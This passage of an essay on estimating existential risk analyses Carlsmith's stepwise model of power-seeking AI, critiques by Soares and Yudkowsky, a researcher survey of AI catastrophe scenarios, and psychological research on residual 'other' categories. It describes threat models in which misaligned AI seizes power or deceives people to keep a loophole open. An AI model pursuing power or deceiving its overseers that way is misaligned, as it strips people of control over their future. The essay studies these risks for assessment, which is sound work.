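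This is a strong argument against simply extending the urn calculation over centuries, but it depends on what happens before the safe AI arrives. Suppose it arrives in 20 years and removes all unforeseen risk from then on. At the usual pace of discovery, a risk of 1 in 30 per century comes to about 0.7% over those 20 years. If discovery runs ten times as fast for the last five of them, people make 65 years' worth of discoveries, and the risk is about 2.2%. The same technology that would end the danger could therefore triple it first. (Whether dangers invented by AI belong under AI or under unforeseen risks is a separate question.)

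MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people cannot leave every problem except alignment to a superintelligence that shares human values. Some dangers will arrive before the superintelligence does, and some chances to prevent dangers will close early. Governments could be slow to use the AI's advice, or a small group could seize control of it. Even a superintelligence might be unable to prevent some dangers, though nobody can say how likely that is. These objections seem to justify an estimate of unforeseen risk well above zero, but an assessor who expects safe superintelligence within a few decades should still give a lower estimate than one who does not.

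Economists also reply that faster progress may shorten a dangerous period. Clancy describes models by Charles Jones (2016) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) in which inventors can work on either ordinary or safety technology. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, but staying alive remains just as important, so a richer society spends more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, growth raises the annual risk at first but also lets society afford to reduce it sooner.

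Suppose the dangerous period lasts 100 years, with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, for a total risk of 9.5%. If faster growth doubles the yearly risk but cuts the period to 40 years, the total falls to 7.7%. If it cuts the period only to 60 years, the total rises to 11.3%.

The answer depends on what ends the dangerous period. If wealth or protective technology ends it, faster progress may help. If it ends when governments have learned to manage powerful inventions, and they learn no faster than they do now, faster progress only adds dangers in the meantime. Both are probably true to some extent, so the question can't be settled from the models without evidence about how quickly institutions adapt.

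Clancy examined whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the harms, concentrating on engineered pandemics. Leaving aside any risk to civilisation itself, he found that they do as long as the new dangers kill less than about an extra 0.15% of the population each year, and the tournament forecasts were well below that. The possible end of civilisation makes the result much less clear, because he estimates that the domain experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, the experts' figures make it better not to speed up science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. That threshold is vastly higher with the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards. His calculation leaves out AI takeover and other new technologies, and he says there is little evidence about the harm from technologies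 not yet invented. Adding an allowance for that harm would weaken the case for speeding up science, and one as large as Ord's 1 in 30 could reverse it.

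## What do stepwise models of AI catastrophe leave out?

Omitted routes to catastrophe are easiest to see in stepwise models of AI risk. These models multiply the probabilities of a series of steps, so their estimates exclude any catastrophe that skips a step.

The best-known of these models is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated a 5% chance that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose control of its future to AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions.

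### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what they could do with power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system with the wrong objectives might have a reason to take power and stop people from taking it back.

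| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
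| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asked readers to put very little weight on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

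In May 2022 he added a note that raised the total to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises. Fairly small changes to them would have been enough. For example, raising the first five premises to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% gives 10%.

### What the 5% does not cover

Carlsmith's model covers only misaligned AI that seeks power. He says in a footnote that this leaves out cases where AI empowers the wrong people, and cases where misalignment leads to catastrophe without power-seeking. The model therefore excludes a dictator who uses obedient AI to rule forever, a terrorist who uses it to build a weapon, and a nuclear war that starts because AI has upset the military balance. It also excludes a future in which people hand over decisions one by one until they have no influence left, if no AI system ever tried to take that influence from them.

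The model also stops at 2070, so a catastrophe in 2080 would not count. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build APS systems by 2070. If such systems were certain to arrive eventually, and equally dangerous whenever they came, the probability for that step would rise from 65% to 100%, and the product would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%.

The same figure applies to anyone who now thinks APS systems are certain to be feasible by 2070 but accepts Carlsmith's other premises. Such confidence is easier to defend than it was in 2021. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how AI might go badly, mentions the OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture. A summary of the model's reasoning filled 125 pages, which the essay takes as clear evidence that the model can make and carry out long plans.

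Carlsmith calls the product of his premises' probabilities a lower bound, even for the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity even if premise 2 were false and there were no strong incentive to build one. Someone might also accidentally release a system that did not look attractive to use. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases, though he calls this adjustment especially unprincipled.

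An addition of that size implies that the six premises cover between 72% and 84% of the risk from power-seeking AI. But in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, his post announcing the draft, Carlsmith said only that he did not see the exceptions making up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10% rather than 6 or 7%. He gave no figure for misuse, war or the other routes he had set aside at the start.

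People sometimes compare the 5% with Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, but Ord's figure covers the century to 2120, and he estimated it directly instead of multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. These differences could explain the twofold gap without any disagreement about AI.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics reject stepwise models entirely. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that anyone can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

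Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* cites an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each stage, and so at most a 2% chance of the nomination. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

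Arbital lists several mistakes that push such estimates down. One is to set the later probabilities too low, because it is hard to imagine how much we would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. Another is to treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump avoided one by winning enough delegates beforehand.

In an invented example, a catastrophe needs six steps. The world is equally likely to be careless, with each step having an 80% chance of happening, or careful, with each having a 20% chance. Before anything has happened, each step therefore has a 50% chance. Multiplying these chances as if the steps were independent gives 0.5^6, or 1.6%. The true probability of all six is the average of 0.8^6 and 0.2^6, or 13.1%.

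Multiplication gives the right answer here if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless, so the probability rises from 50% for the first step to 68% for the second and almost 80% for the sixth. The product of all six probabilities is 13.1%.

The method is therefore not a fallacy in itself, but correct conditional probabilities give only the probability of the chain in the model. If the same catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps, their product would underestimate its total probability, and the assessor would have to add the probability of the other routes.

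### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied Yudkowsky's criticism to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He argues that people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability of about 50%. The overall probability for *n* steps then tends towards 1 in 2^*n*, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three.

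Carlsmith tried to guard against this by adding a version with three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. The similarity is weak reassurance, because he deliberately made his numbers consistent across the versions.

Soares also made estimates using both versions. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His figures for the six premises came to 69%. The eight-point difference is some evidence that extra steps lower an estimate, even when the estimator is watching for the effect. Soares thought his true figure was higher than either, partly because some catastrophes would not fit the premises.

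Omitted routes cannot explain much of the disagreement between Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates. With three premises, Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's, and all of that difference comes from steps that both estimates include. Even if the omitted routes made up half of the risk from power-seeking AI, including them would only double Carlsmith's figure.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to go wrong, and that it is right to multiply the probabilities when, for example, somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. In the report, he adds that a direct guess can hide how many conditions the answer depends on. A commenter on his announcement wrote that good forecasters often break questions down in this way, because people tend to overestimate the chance that a dramatic event will follow from a suggestive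 beginning. The forecasters' practice seems a better guide to the method than Silver's error, because Arbital chose that example for being an error.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares instead lists what he thinks has to go right: the state of the world must allow someone to use advanced AI to make things good, researchers must solve alignment in time, and the organisations that build the first such systems must handle them well. A failure in any of these areas could be enough for ruin, which he thinks is more than 90% likely within our lifetimes.

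In his review of Carlsmith, Soares illustrates this kind of argument with three conditions for survival, whose probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% multiply to a 22.5% chance that humanity survives. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three, since a field that was not very competent could still solve an easy version of the alignment problem. A commenter on the 2022 post, titotal, similarly objected that Soares assumes without argument that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Both objections seem right, so an estimate built from Soares's list would need extra terms for the ways humanity could fail a condition and still survive.

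Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated, so the chance of meeting them all is higher than the product of their separate chances. He also leaves out misuse, which he considers a more moderate problem, so the post does not cover every route to AI catastrophe, despite its title.

A long list of routes can also mislead. If 20 independent routes each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 64%. At 1% each, it is 18%. Few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance for a scenario they have only just imagined. An "other" term with no limit on its size is worse because it could justify any total, so whoever adds one needs a reason for its size.

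### What AI researchers put under "other scenarios"

One possible source for the size is a survey of people who study the question. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent one to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of these scenarios was responsible:

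- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- People accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and the systems later turn on humanity.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- AI makes a war between humans possible or worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.
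- Other scenarios.

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* explains the problem with easily measured goals using the example of an AI told to reduce the crime rate. The AI might make crimes harder to report, then deceive anyone who could close the loophole.

The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, 20%, and an average of 25%. The medians add up to at most 82.5%, for the same reason that medians failed to add up in the 2022 forecasting tournament. The average is therefore the better guide to the share given to "other scenarios".

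Although these researchers were specialists, they thought that what happens might well not be among the five best-known scenarios. But they were very unsure, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die). Someone who knew nothing and divided the probability evenly among the five scenarios and "other" would give each 17%, not far below the researchers' median for "other". Psychologists' experiments with fault trees, which are branching lists of causes, show that the choice of categories can affect the answers.

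The medians are similar mainly because respondents' strong and conflicting opinions cancelled out. Almost all respondents (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Even spreads within individual answers can therefore explain at most part of the similarity.

Some respondents described the scenarios they meant by "other". Most of these scenarios had no public write-up, and researchers had explored the rest less than the five on the survey form. In this report's terms, they were omitted routes rather than unforeseen risks, because respondents had described them. But an outside assessor could not have included the ones without a public write-up in a model.

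Almost all of the scenarios, apart from a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. These changes make it more plausible that important scenarios were still missing in 2020. They are weaker evidence about the total risk, because a researcher can divide the same overall risk estimate among more scenarios.

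### From a share to a total

If a model covers a known share of all AI catastrophes, the total is easy to calculate:

total risk = risk from the modelled route ÷ the route's share of the total

If a modelled route to AI catastrophe has a 5% probability and accounts for half of the total risk, the total is 5% ÷ 0.5, or 10%. The omitted routes contribute the other 5 percentage points. This assumes that the assessor assigns each catastrophe to a single route. The table shows how the total changes with the modelled route's share.

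| Modelled route's share of all AI catastrophe | Total if the modelled route is 5% | Total if the modelled route is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 75% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 5% | 100% | Impossible |

If a model covers most of the risk, its estimate needs only a small correction, and the exact share it covers hardly matters. The total depends almost entirely on that share when the model covers little of the risk, and nobody knows the share well. For example, if the modelled risk is 5%, the total is 50% if the model covers a tenth of the risk, but 20% if it covers a quarter.

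Carlsmith's 5% would imply a total of 10% if it covered the same risk as the survey's three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control, to which the median respondent gave a combined 50%. The two match only roughly. The survey had no deadline, whereas Carlsmith's model stops at 2070. The scenario about easily measured goals need not involve power-seeking, so part of that 50% may be outside his model.

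A more serious problem is that the share of total risk a person assigns to a route depends on the same beliefs as their estimate for that route. Dividing Soares's 77% estimate by the survey's 50% share gives a total risk of 154%. Because the total can't exceed 100%, anyone who thinks one route has a 77% chance must think it accounts for at least 77% of the total.

Less extreme combinations can go just as wrong without giving an impossible answer. Here are two invented assessors:

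| | Power-seeking AI | Other AI routes | Total | Share from power-seeking AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | 20% | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Assessor B | 1% | 4% | 5% | 20% |

A and B nearly agree about the other routes. Yet dividing A's figure for power-seeking AI by B's share gives a total of 100%, and dividing B's figure by A's share gives 1.25%. Neither assessor believes the total is close to either number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people include different scenarios in "doom" and have no standard method for estimating it, so published estimates of AI risk are especially easy to mismatch in this way.

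It is safer to multiply the survey's shares by the same respondents' estimates of the total risk. Their median estimate for existential catastrophe from AI was about 10%, so a 20 to 25% share for "other scenarios" would be 2 to 2.5 percentage points. This is still rough, since individual estimates of the total ranged from 0.1% to 100%. But it is not far below Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 (about 3.3%) for all unforeseen risks from human activity, and all of it would be counted under AI.

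The formula can also mislead someone who revises their estimate. When Carlsmith's estimate doubled from 5% to 10%, a fixed modelled share of one half would also have doubled the risk from omitted routes, from 5 percentage points to 10. But a new reason to fear power-seeking AI does not make terrorism or war more likely. If the risk from omitted routes stayed at 5 points, the total would rise to 15% and the modelled share to two thirds. An assessor should therefore estimate the risk from omitted routes directly, in percentage points, and use the share only as a check.

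### Were newer routes already in "other"?

Some routes have received much more attention since the survey, including gradual disempowerment, which researchers discussed under that name in 2025. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a slow loss of human control over large systems that people depend on, such as politics, the economy or culture. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that it need not begin with a disaster. People could survive and even prosper, but it would be an existential catastrophe if they lost their influence over the future and had no realistic way of getting it back.

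Another is the AI-enabled coup, also studied in 2025, in which a small group uses AI to take over a state. Rulers have so far needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* warns that AI systems would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to pursue its opponents.

Respondents who were worried about coups probably didn't count them under the survey's "other", because the form already had a scenario for deliberate misuse. Astral Codex Ten's summary of that scenario gave examples that included a dictatorship using AI to crush dissent and entrench itself forever.

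Gradual disempowerment is harder to place among the survey's scenarios. The scenario about easily measured goals also ended with people permanently losing influence, but it required AI systems to pursue the wrong goals. People could lose influence just as permanently even if every system did what its owner asked, because companies and governments might stop needing them. A respondent would have had to put that version under "other" or stretch one of the named scenarios to fit it. It is unclear from the survey's published summary whether anybody suggested it.

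These later routes are weak support for a large "other" term, because one was largely on the 2020 list and the other was partly on it. They matter more for Carlsmith's total, because his model leaves out coups and includes gradual disempowerment only if misaligned AI systems seek power along the way.

Newer models have not solved the problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates the probability of doom as

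*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the chance of transformative AI, *p*₂ is the chance that it takes over, *p*₃ is the chance that it is misaligned, and *p*₄ is the chance that people cannot correct it even if it is aligned. The formula adds two routes, both through an AI takeover, and has no term for anything else. If transformative AI arrives and does not take over, the outcome counts as benign, even if a human dictator controls the AI.

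Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish gradual disempowerment from routes that pass through a disaster, and warn that blocking one route does not settle the overall risk. They estimate no probabilities. No AI risk model from 2025 or 2026 seems to include an explicit, quantified "other" term.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up* comes closest to estimating the risk that stepwise models leave out. Its catch-all, which it calls a "hot mess", covers catastrophes with no single cause, and the essay guesses that if advanced AI does turn out badly, this is how it will happen. The essay gives no figure, but if its guess means that the catch-all accounts for more than half of the risk, the total would be more than twice the risk from its named scenarios.

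Moving that share to another model would be a mistake, because what a catch-all category contains depends on the rest of the list. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews lists that divide the subject in different ways. One has misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance, while another has only decisive and accumulative risks, which leaves little room for an "other" category. The essay's example of a hot mess would have counted as a war in the 2020 survey, though it begins with job losses and a terrorist attack and continues with a secret race between the United States and China before ending with the temptation to strike first.

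## Do people give too little probability to "everything else"?

The probability people give to "other" depends partly on which categories are listed beside it. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly with familiar subjects such as car faults and causes of death. People in their experiments usually gave "other" too little probability, but the same research describes a second tendency that can lead people to give it too much.

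### The car that would not start

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe the best-known experiment, which they had published two years earlier. They asked college students to think of 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many were due to each of several causes. One group saw the full fault tree, which had six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with only three of the six main branches. In the instructions, the researchers warned every group that the main categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

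Someone who noticed what a short tree left out would have counted the missing causes under "other". People with the short tree should therefore have given "other" the same share that people with the full tree gave to the missing branches and "other" combined.

| Cause | Students, full tree | Students, short tree 1 | Students, short tree 2 | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, short tree 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
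| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% | 10.8% | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% | 24.8% | – |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% | 2.5% | – |
| **All other problems** | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% | 6.0% | 21.5% |
| **What "other" should have received** | | 46.8% | 61.1% | | 44.1% |

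On the first short tree, the probability people gave to "other" should have grown sixfold, but it did not double. They assigned most of the shortfall to the branches still listed.

Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake, and Slovic and colleagues judged them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That judgment seems harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability (15.5 of 38.1 percentage points) into "other", while students who saw the same short tree moved 16%. The two groups of mechanics were small (13 and 16 people), so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

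In a second study, people who saw a short tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. If the same happens with catastrophes, a short list lowers assessors' estimates of the total risk as well as the share they assign to unlisted causes.

The figures for what "other" should have received come from people's answers, not from garage records. Naming a cause may make it seem more common than it is. If so, the full tree led people to overestimate the six named branches, and 46.8% is too high. The two groups of students gave contradictory answers, so at least one group was wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which.

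### Forgetting, stretching and trusting the list

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate three explanations for why people give too little probability to "all other problems". The first is availability. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the words "all other problems" bring few to mind. The second is ambiguity. Someone who sees no branch for the starting system might count a bad connection to the starter motor as a battery problem rather than under "other". The third is credibility, since people may assume that whoever drew the fault tree included everything important.

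Of these explanations, only availability clearly implies that the residual category is too small. If the cause is ambiguity, the missing probability is already counted in another category. For example, an assessor whose list omits mirror life may have counted it under engineered pandemics, and adding more for unlisted risks would count it twice. If the cause is credibility, the size of the error depends on how good the list is.

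*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports four later experiments. In the first, people who knew more about the subject came closer to the right share for "other" but still gave it too little. In the second, people who had to think of more reasons for the failure gave "other" a smaller share than people who had to think of fewer. Those asked for more reasons had found the task harder, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. Further experiments suggested that people with little knowledge rely on how easy recall feels, whereas people with more knowledge rely on what they recall.

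This is a problem for anyone who estimates unforeseen risk by brainstorming. A group that tries to name ten unheard-of catastrophes and gets stuck after three might lower its estimate. But we would expect the group to get stuck whether unforeseen dangers are common or rare, because nobody can recall a danger that nobody has described. For the same reason, it does not help much to judge by the examples recalled instead of by how easily they came to mind.

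### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such results, which they called support theory. In *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description *A* has some support, *s*(*A*), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that *A* is true rather than *B* is

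*s*(*A*) ÷ (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

People usually give a broad description less support than they give its parts in total when the parts are named separately. We can write the support for the broad description as *w* times that total, where *w* is usually between 0 and 1.

The car experiment gives a rough estimate of *w*. If the students' percentages on the full tree measure support, the three remaining branches of the first short tree have 53.3 points of support, and everything now packed into "other" has 46.8. If *w* is 0.19, so that packing leaves 19% of that support, "other" has 8.9 points and its predicted share is 8.9 ÷ (8.9 + 53.3), or 14.3%. The students gave 14.0%. With the same *w*, the predicted share for the second short tree is 22.9%, and the students gave 22.7%. To fit the mechanics' answers, *w* would have to be about 0.35.

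One objection is that unpacking works as a hint, because people might reasonably assume a cause is common if a researcher mentions it. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%, even though a telephone number gives no hint about family size.

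Unpacking can affect decisions too. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) cites a 1993 experiment in which many people would pay more for insurance covering hospitalisation for "any disease or accident" than for "any reason", although the second policy covers everything the first does. Unpacking also affects people who use residual categories in their work. In one experiment, 32 men experienced in planning searches estimated the chance that a fictional missing person had left the search area. Those who first considered five ways of leaving it gave a higher probability than those who first considered scenarios in which the person was still inside.

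Unpacking a category can also lower its estimated probability when the named parts are unlikely. In another study, students gave "death from a natural cause" a higher probability than the same category described through unlikely examples. Readers or assessors who start from the Global Challenges report's far-fetched examples of "unknown consequences" may likewise give the whole category a lower probability than they would have with no examples.

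Ord, by contrast, split his residual category into "unforeseen" and "other" risks, which would tend to raise their total. Both effects would therefore tend to make Ord's figure higher than the Global Challenges report's, but they are unlikely to explain much of the difference. The largest discrepancy in the car experiment was a little over threefold, whereas Ord's figure is at least 33 times the report's.

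### Drifting towards equal shares

People who know little about a set of possibilities tend to start by giving each the same probability. Without a forecast, for example, they might give Sunday a 1 in 7 chance of being the hottest day of the week. Psychologists call this starting point an ignorance prior, and it depends on how people divide up the possibilities. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich compared two ways of asking about the same event. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day leads people to think of two outcomes, yes and no, and moves their answers towards 1 in 2. Asking which day will be hottest leads them to think of seven, and moves their answers towards 1 in 7.

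Knowing something about the subject does not remove the effect. In one study, people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the chance that the applicant would get a job. The median estimate was 40% when the wording made them think of two outcomes, an offer or no offer, and 23% when it made them compare her with the other applicants.

The original samples were small, with 73 people in the job study. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans and found weaker effects. The effect appeared again in the weather and job questions, but not consistently in a question about share prices or a choice between a sure $10 and a bet. It seems to be real but less dependable than the early results suggested.

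Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, named this habit partition dependence. They argue that people start by giving each category they see an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. In their five studies, the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis still showed it. They found that availability, ambiguity and a wish to follow the experimenter's hints could not fully explain it. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* cites evidence of the same bias among professional forecasters.

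A later paper by Clemen and Canan Ulu, *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, models a judgement as a mixture of evidence and equal shares. For *n* categories, this can be written as

judged share = λ × share based on the evidence + (1 − λ) × 1/*n*

where λ is the weight a person puts on the evidence, from 0 to 1. For six boxes, 1/*n* is about 17%.

A tendency towards equal shares cannot by itself explain the results of the car experiment. If the students had ignored the evidence completely and given every branch an equal share, those with the full tree would have given 57% (four sevenths) to "other" and the three branches missing from a short tree combined. Those with a short tree would have given 25% to "other", which is 32 percentage points less. That is the largest fall that a tendency towards equal shares can produce. The actual falls were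 33 and 38 points, and the students clearly used the evidence, since on the full tree they gave the battery five times as much probability as mischief. Something about the "other" box itself must have lowered its share further, and its vagueness is the obvious candidate.

### Too little or too much?

Vagueness lowers the share of a residual category. Equal division raises that share if it should be less than 1/*n* and lowers it if it should be more. The next table combines the two effects for a list of six categories. It uses the students' *w* of 0.19 and assumes that people then put half their weight on the evidence and half on equal shares. The one-half weight is invented, and the order of the two effects is a guess.

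| Share the residual category deserves | Share after the discount for vagueness | Share after drifting halfway to 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 9% |
| 20% | 5% | 11% |
| 40% | 11% | 14% |

When the "everything else" category should get 5%, people give it nearly twice that, and when it should get 40%, they give it about a third of that. Their estimates are about right only when the correct figure is near 9%. The estimates also vary too little, since an eightfold difference in the correct probability changes what people report by only 5 percentage points.

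An answer above the equal share is easier to interpret, because a drift towards the equal share would have lowered it. In a survey with six boxes, where the equal share is about 17%, AI researchers gave "other scenarios" a median of 20%.

An assessor can test for partition dependence by redrawing the list. Splitting "war" into nuclear and conventional war does not change what falls outside the list, so the share for everything else should stay the same. If it drops, the number of boxes was affecting the answer. Replacing single figures with ranges does not solve the problem, because *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found partition dependence in the lower and upper limits that untrained people gave. Clemen and Ulu's model implies a numerical correction: subtract the part of the answer that comes from equal shares, then divide by λ. With six boxes and a λ of 0.7,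 a stated 10% becomes (10 − 5) ÷ 0.7, or about 7%. But this requires knowing λ, and their evidence that such corrections work is preliminary.

### Very small probabilities

Estimating the chance of an unforeseen catastrophe this century differs from dividing 100 car faults among seven boxes because it concerns a single event that either happens or does not. The natural ignorance prior is therefore 1 in 2. When the right answer is tiny, even a slight pull towards one half greatly raises the estimate. Suppose an assessor's evidence supports the Global Challenges figure of 0.1%, but the assessor gives 6.5% of the weight to one half. The estimate becomes 0.935 × 0.1% + 0.065 × 50%, or about 3.3%, which is Ord's figure. Nothing suggests that Ord reached his estimate this way, but the calculation shows that a small bias would be enough to produce it.

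People tend to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones, as Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978). Slovic and colleagues report that people put annual American deaths from botulism at 183, when there were 2, and from heart disease at about 24,000, when there were 738,000. People also overestimated deaths from dramatic causes that newspapers covered heavily, such as tornadoes and homicide. An unforeseen catastrophe would be rare, which should raise estimates of its probability, but it gets no news coverage, so the second bias should not raise them.

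The form of the question can matter more than either bias. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment on the death rates of various illnesses and accidents. People who estimated how many of every 100,000 influenza patients die gave an average of 393. Others learned how many people had caught influenza and estimated how many of them died, which worked out to 6 per 100,000. The true figure was 1. This makes the gap between answers given as percentages and answers given as odds in the forecasting tournament's public survey less surprising, though that gap was far larger.

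Even so, a probability near zero for "everything else" isn't safe. In another experiment, people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90% of the time. The questions were easy to get wrong from memory, since many people recall homicides more readily than suicides. But someone who feels sure that a list of catastrophes is complete is also relying on memory.

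### From car faults to catastrophes

The students with the short trees had overlooked things they knew. Most people have heard of ignition trouble, and a longer list was enough to remind them. So the experiment is good evidence about unlisted risks and omitted routes, which an assessor could find by reading more or asking a specialist. It is much weaker evidence about unforeseen risks, because no list can remind anyone of something nobody has thought of.

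The advantage of expertise may not carry over to existential risk either. Mechanics find out what was wrong with a car when they repair it, so they gradually learn how often the cause is something unusual. Specialists in existential risk know more than most people about pandemics or AI, but they have had no such feedback about which catastrophes end civilisation. Their knowledge might even make unnamed risks easier to neglect by making the named ones more vivid.

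The students, however, were filling in a form about a subject they had little reason to care about, while Ord and Bostrom thought deliberately about what their lists might lack. Ord also argued from how much earlier lists would have missed, which does not require imagining any particular danger. This reasoning should be less vulnerable to availability than a quick guess about car trouble, though the final number is still a judgement.

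Correcting published estimates with the numbers from the car experiment would therefore be a mistake. Treating Ord's figure as a packed judgement and correcting for the students' underestimate would raise the share of unforeseen risks from about a fifth of his total to 57%. Using the mechanics' underestimate instead would give 42%. Either correction assumes that Ord neglected unforeseen dangers as badly as the students or mechanics neglected faults they already knew about, but he arrived at his estimate by thinking about that kind of neglect.

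## How do engineers and insurers put numbers on hazards they have not listed?

Engineers and insurers can check their estimates against records of past failures and losses, which nobody can do for Ord's allowance for unforeseen risks. They have these records because there are many reactors, rockets and insurance policies, and some of them fail or lead to claims. The records show how much risk a careful list of hazards tends to leave out.

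### Nuclear reactors and completeness uncertainty

Core meltdowns are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability by counting them, so probabilistic risk assessment builds the estimate from smaller failures. Analysts list the events that could start an accident and trace what follows if each safety system works or fails. They multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in a meltdown, then add the results to get the total risk. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the emergency cooling fails one time in 50 when that happens. That path contributes 1 in 50,000 per year. The method is a stepwise model with thousands of paths instead of one, and it leaves out any path the analysts have not identified.

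The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first full assessment of this kind. It estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The commission then had a group under the physicist Harold Lewis review the study, and in 1978 the group reported that the method was sound but that the study greatly understated its margin of error. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. It added that nobody can prove a set of accident paths complete, so analysts can only try to show that the risk from any paths they left out is small. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

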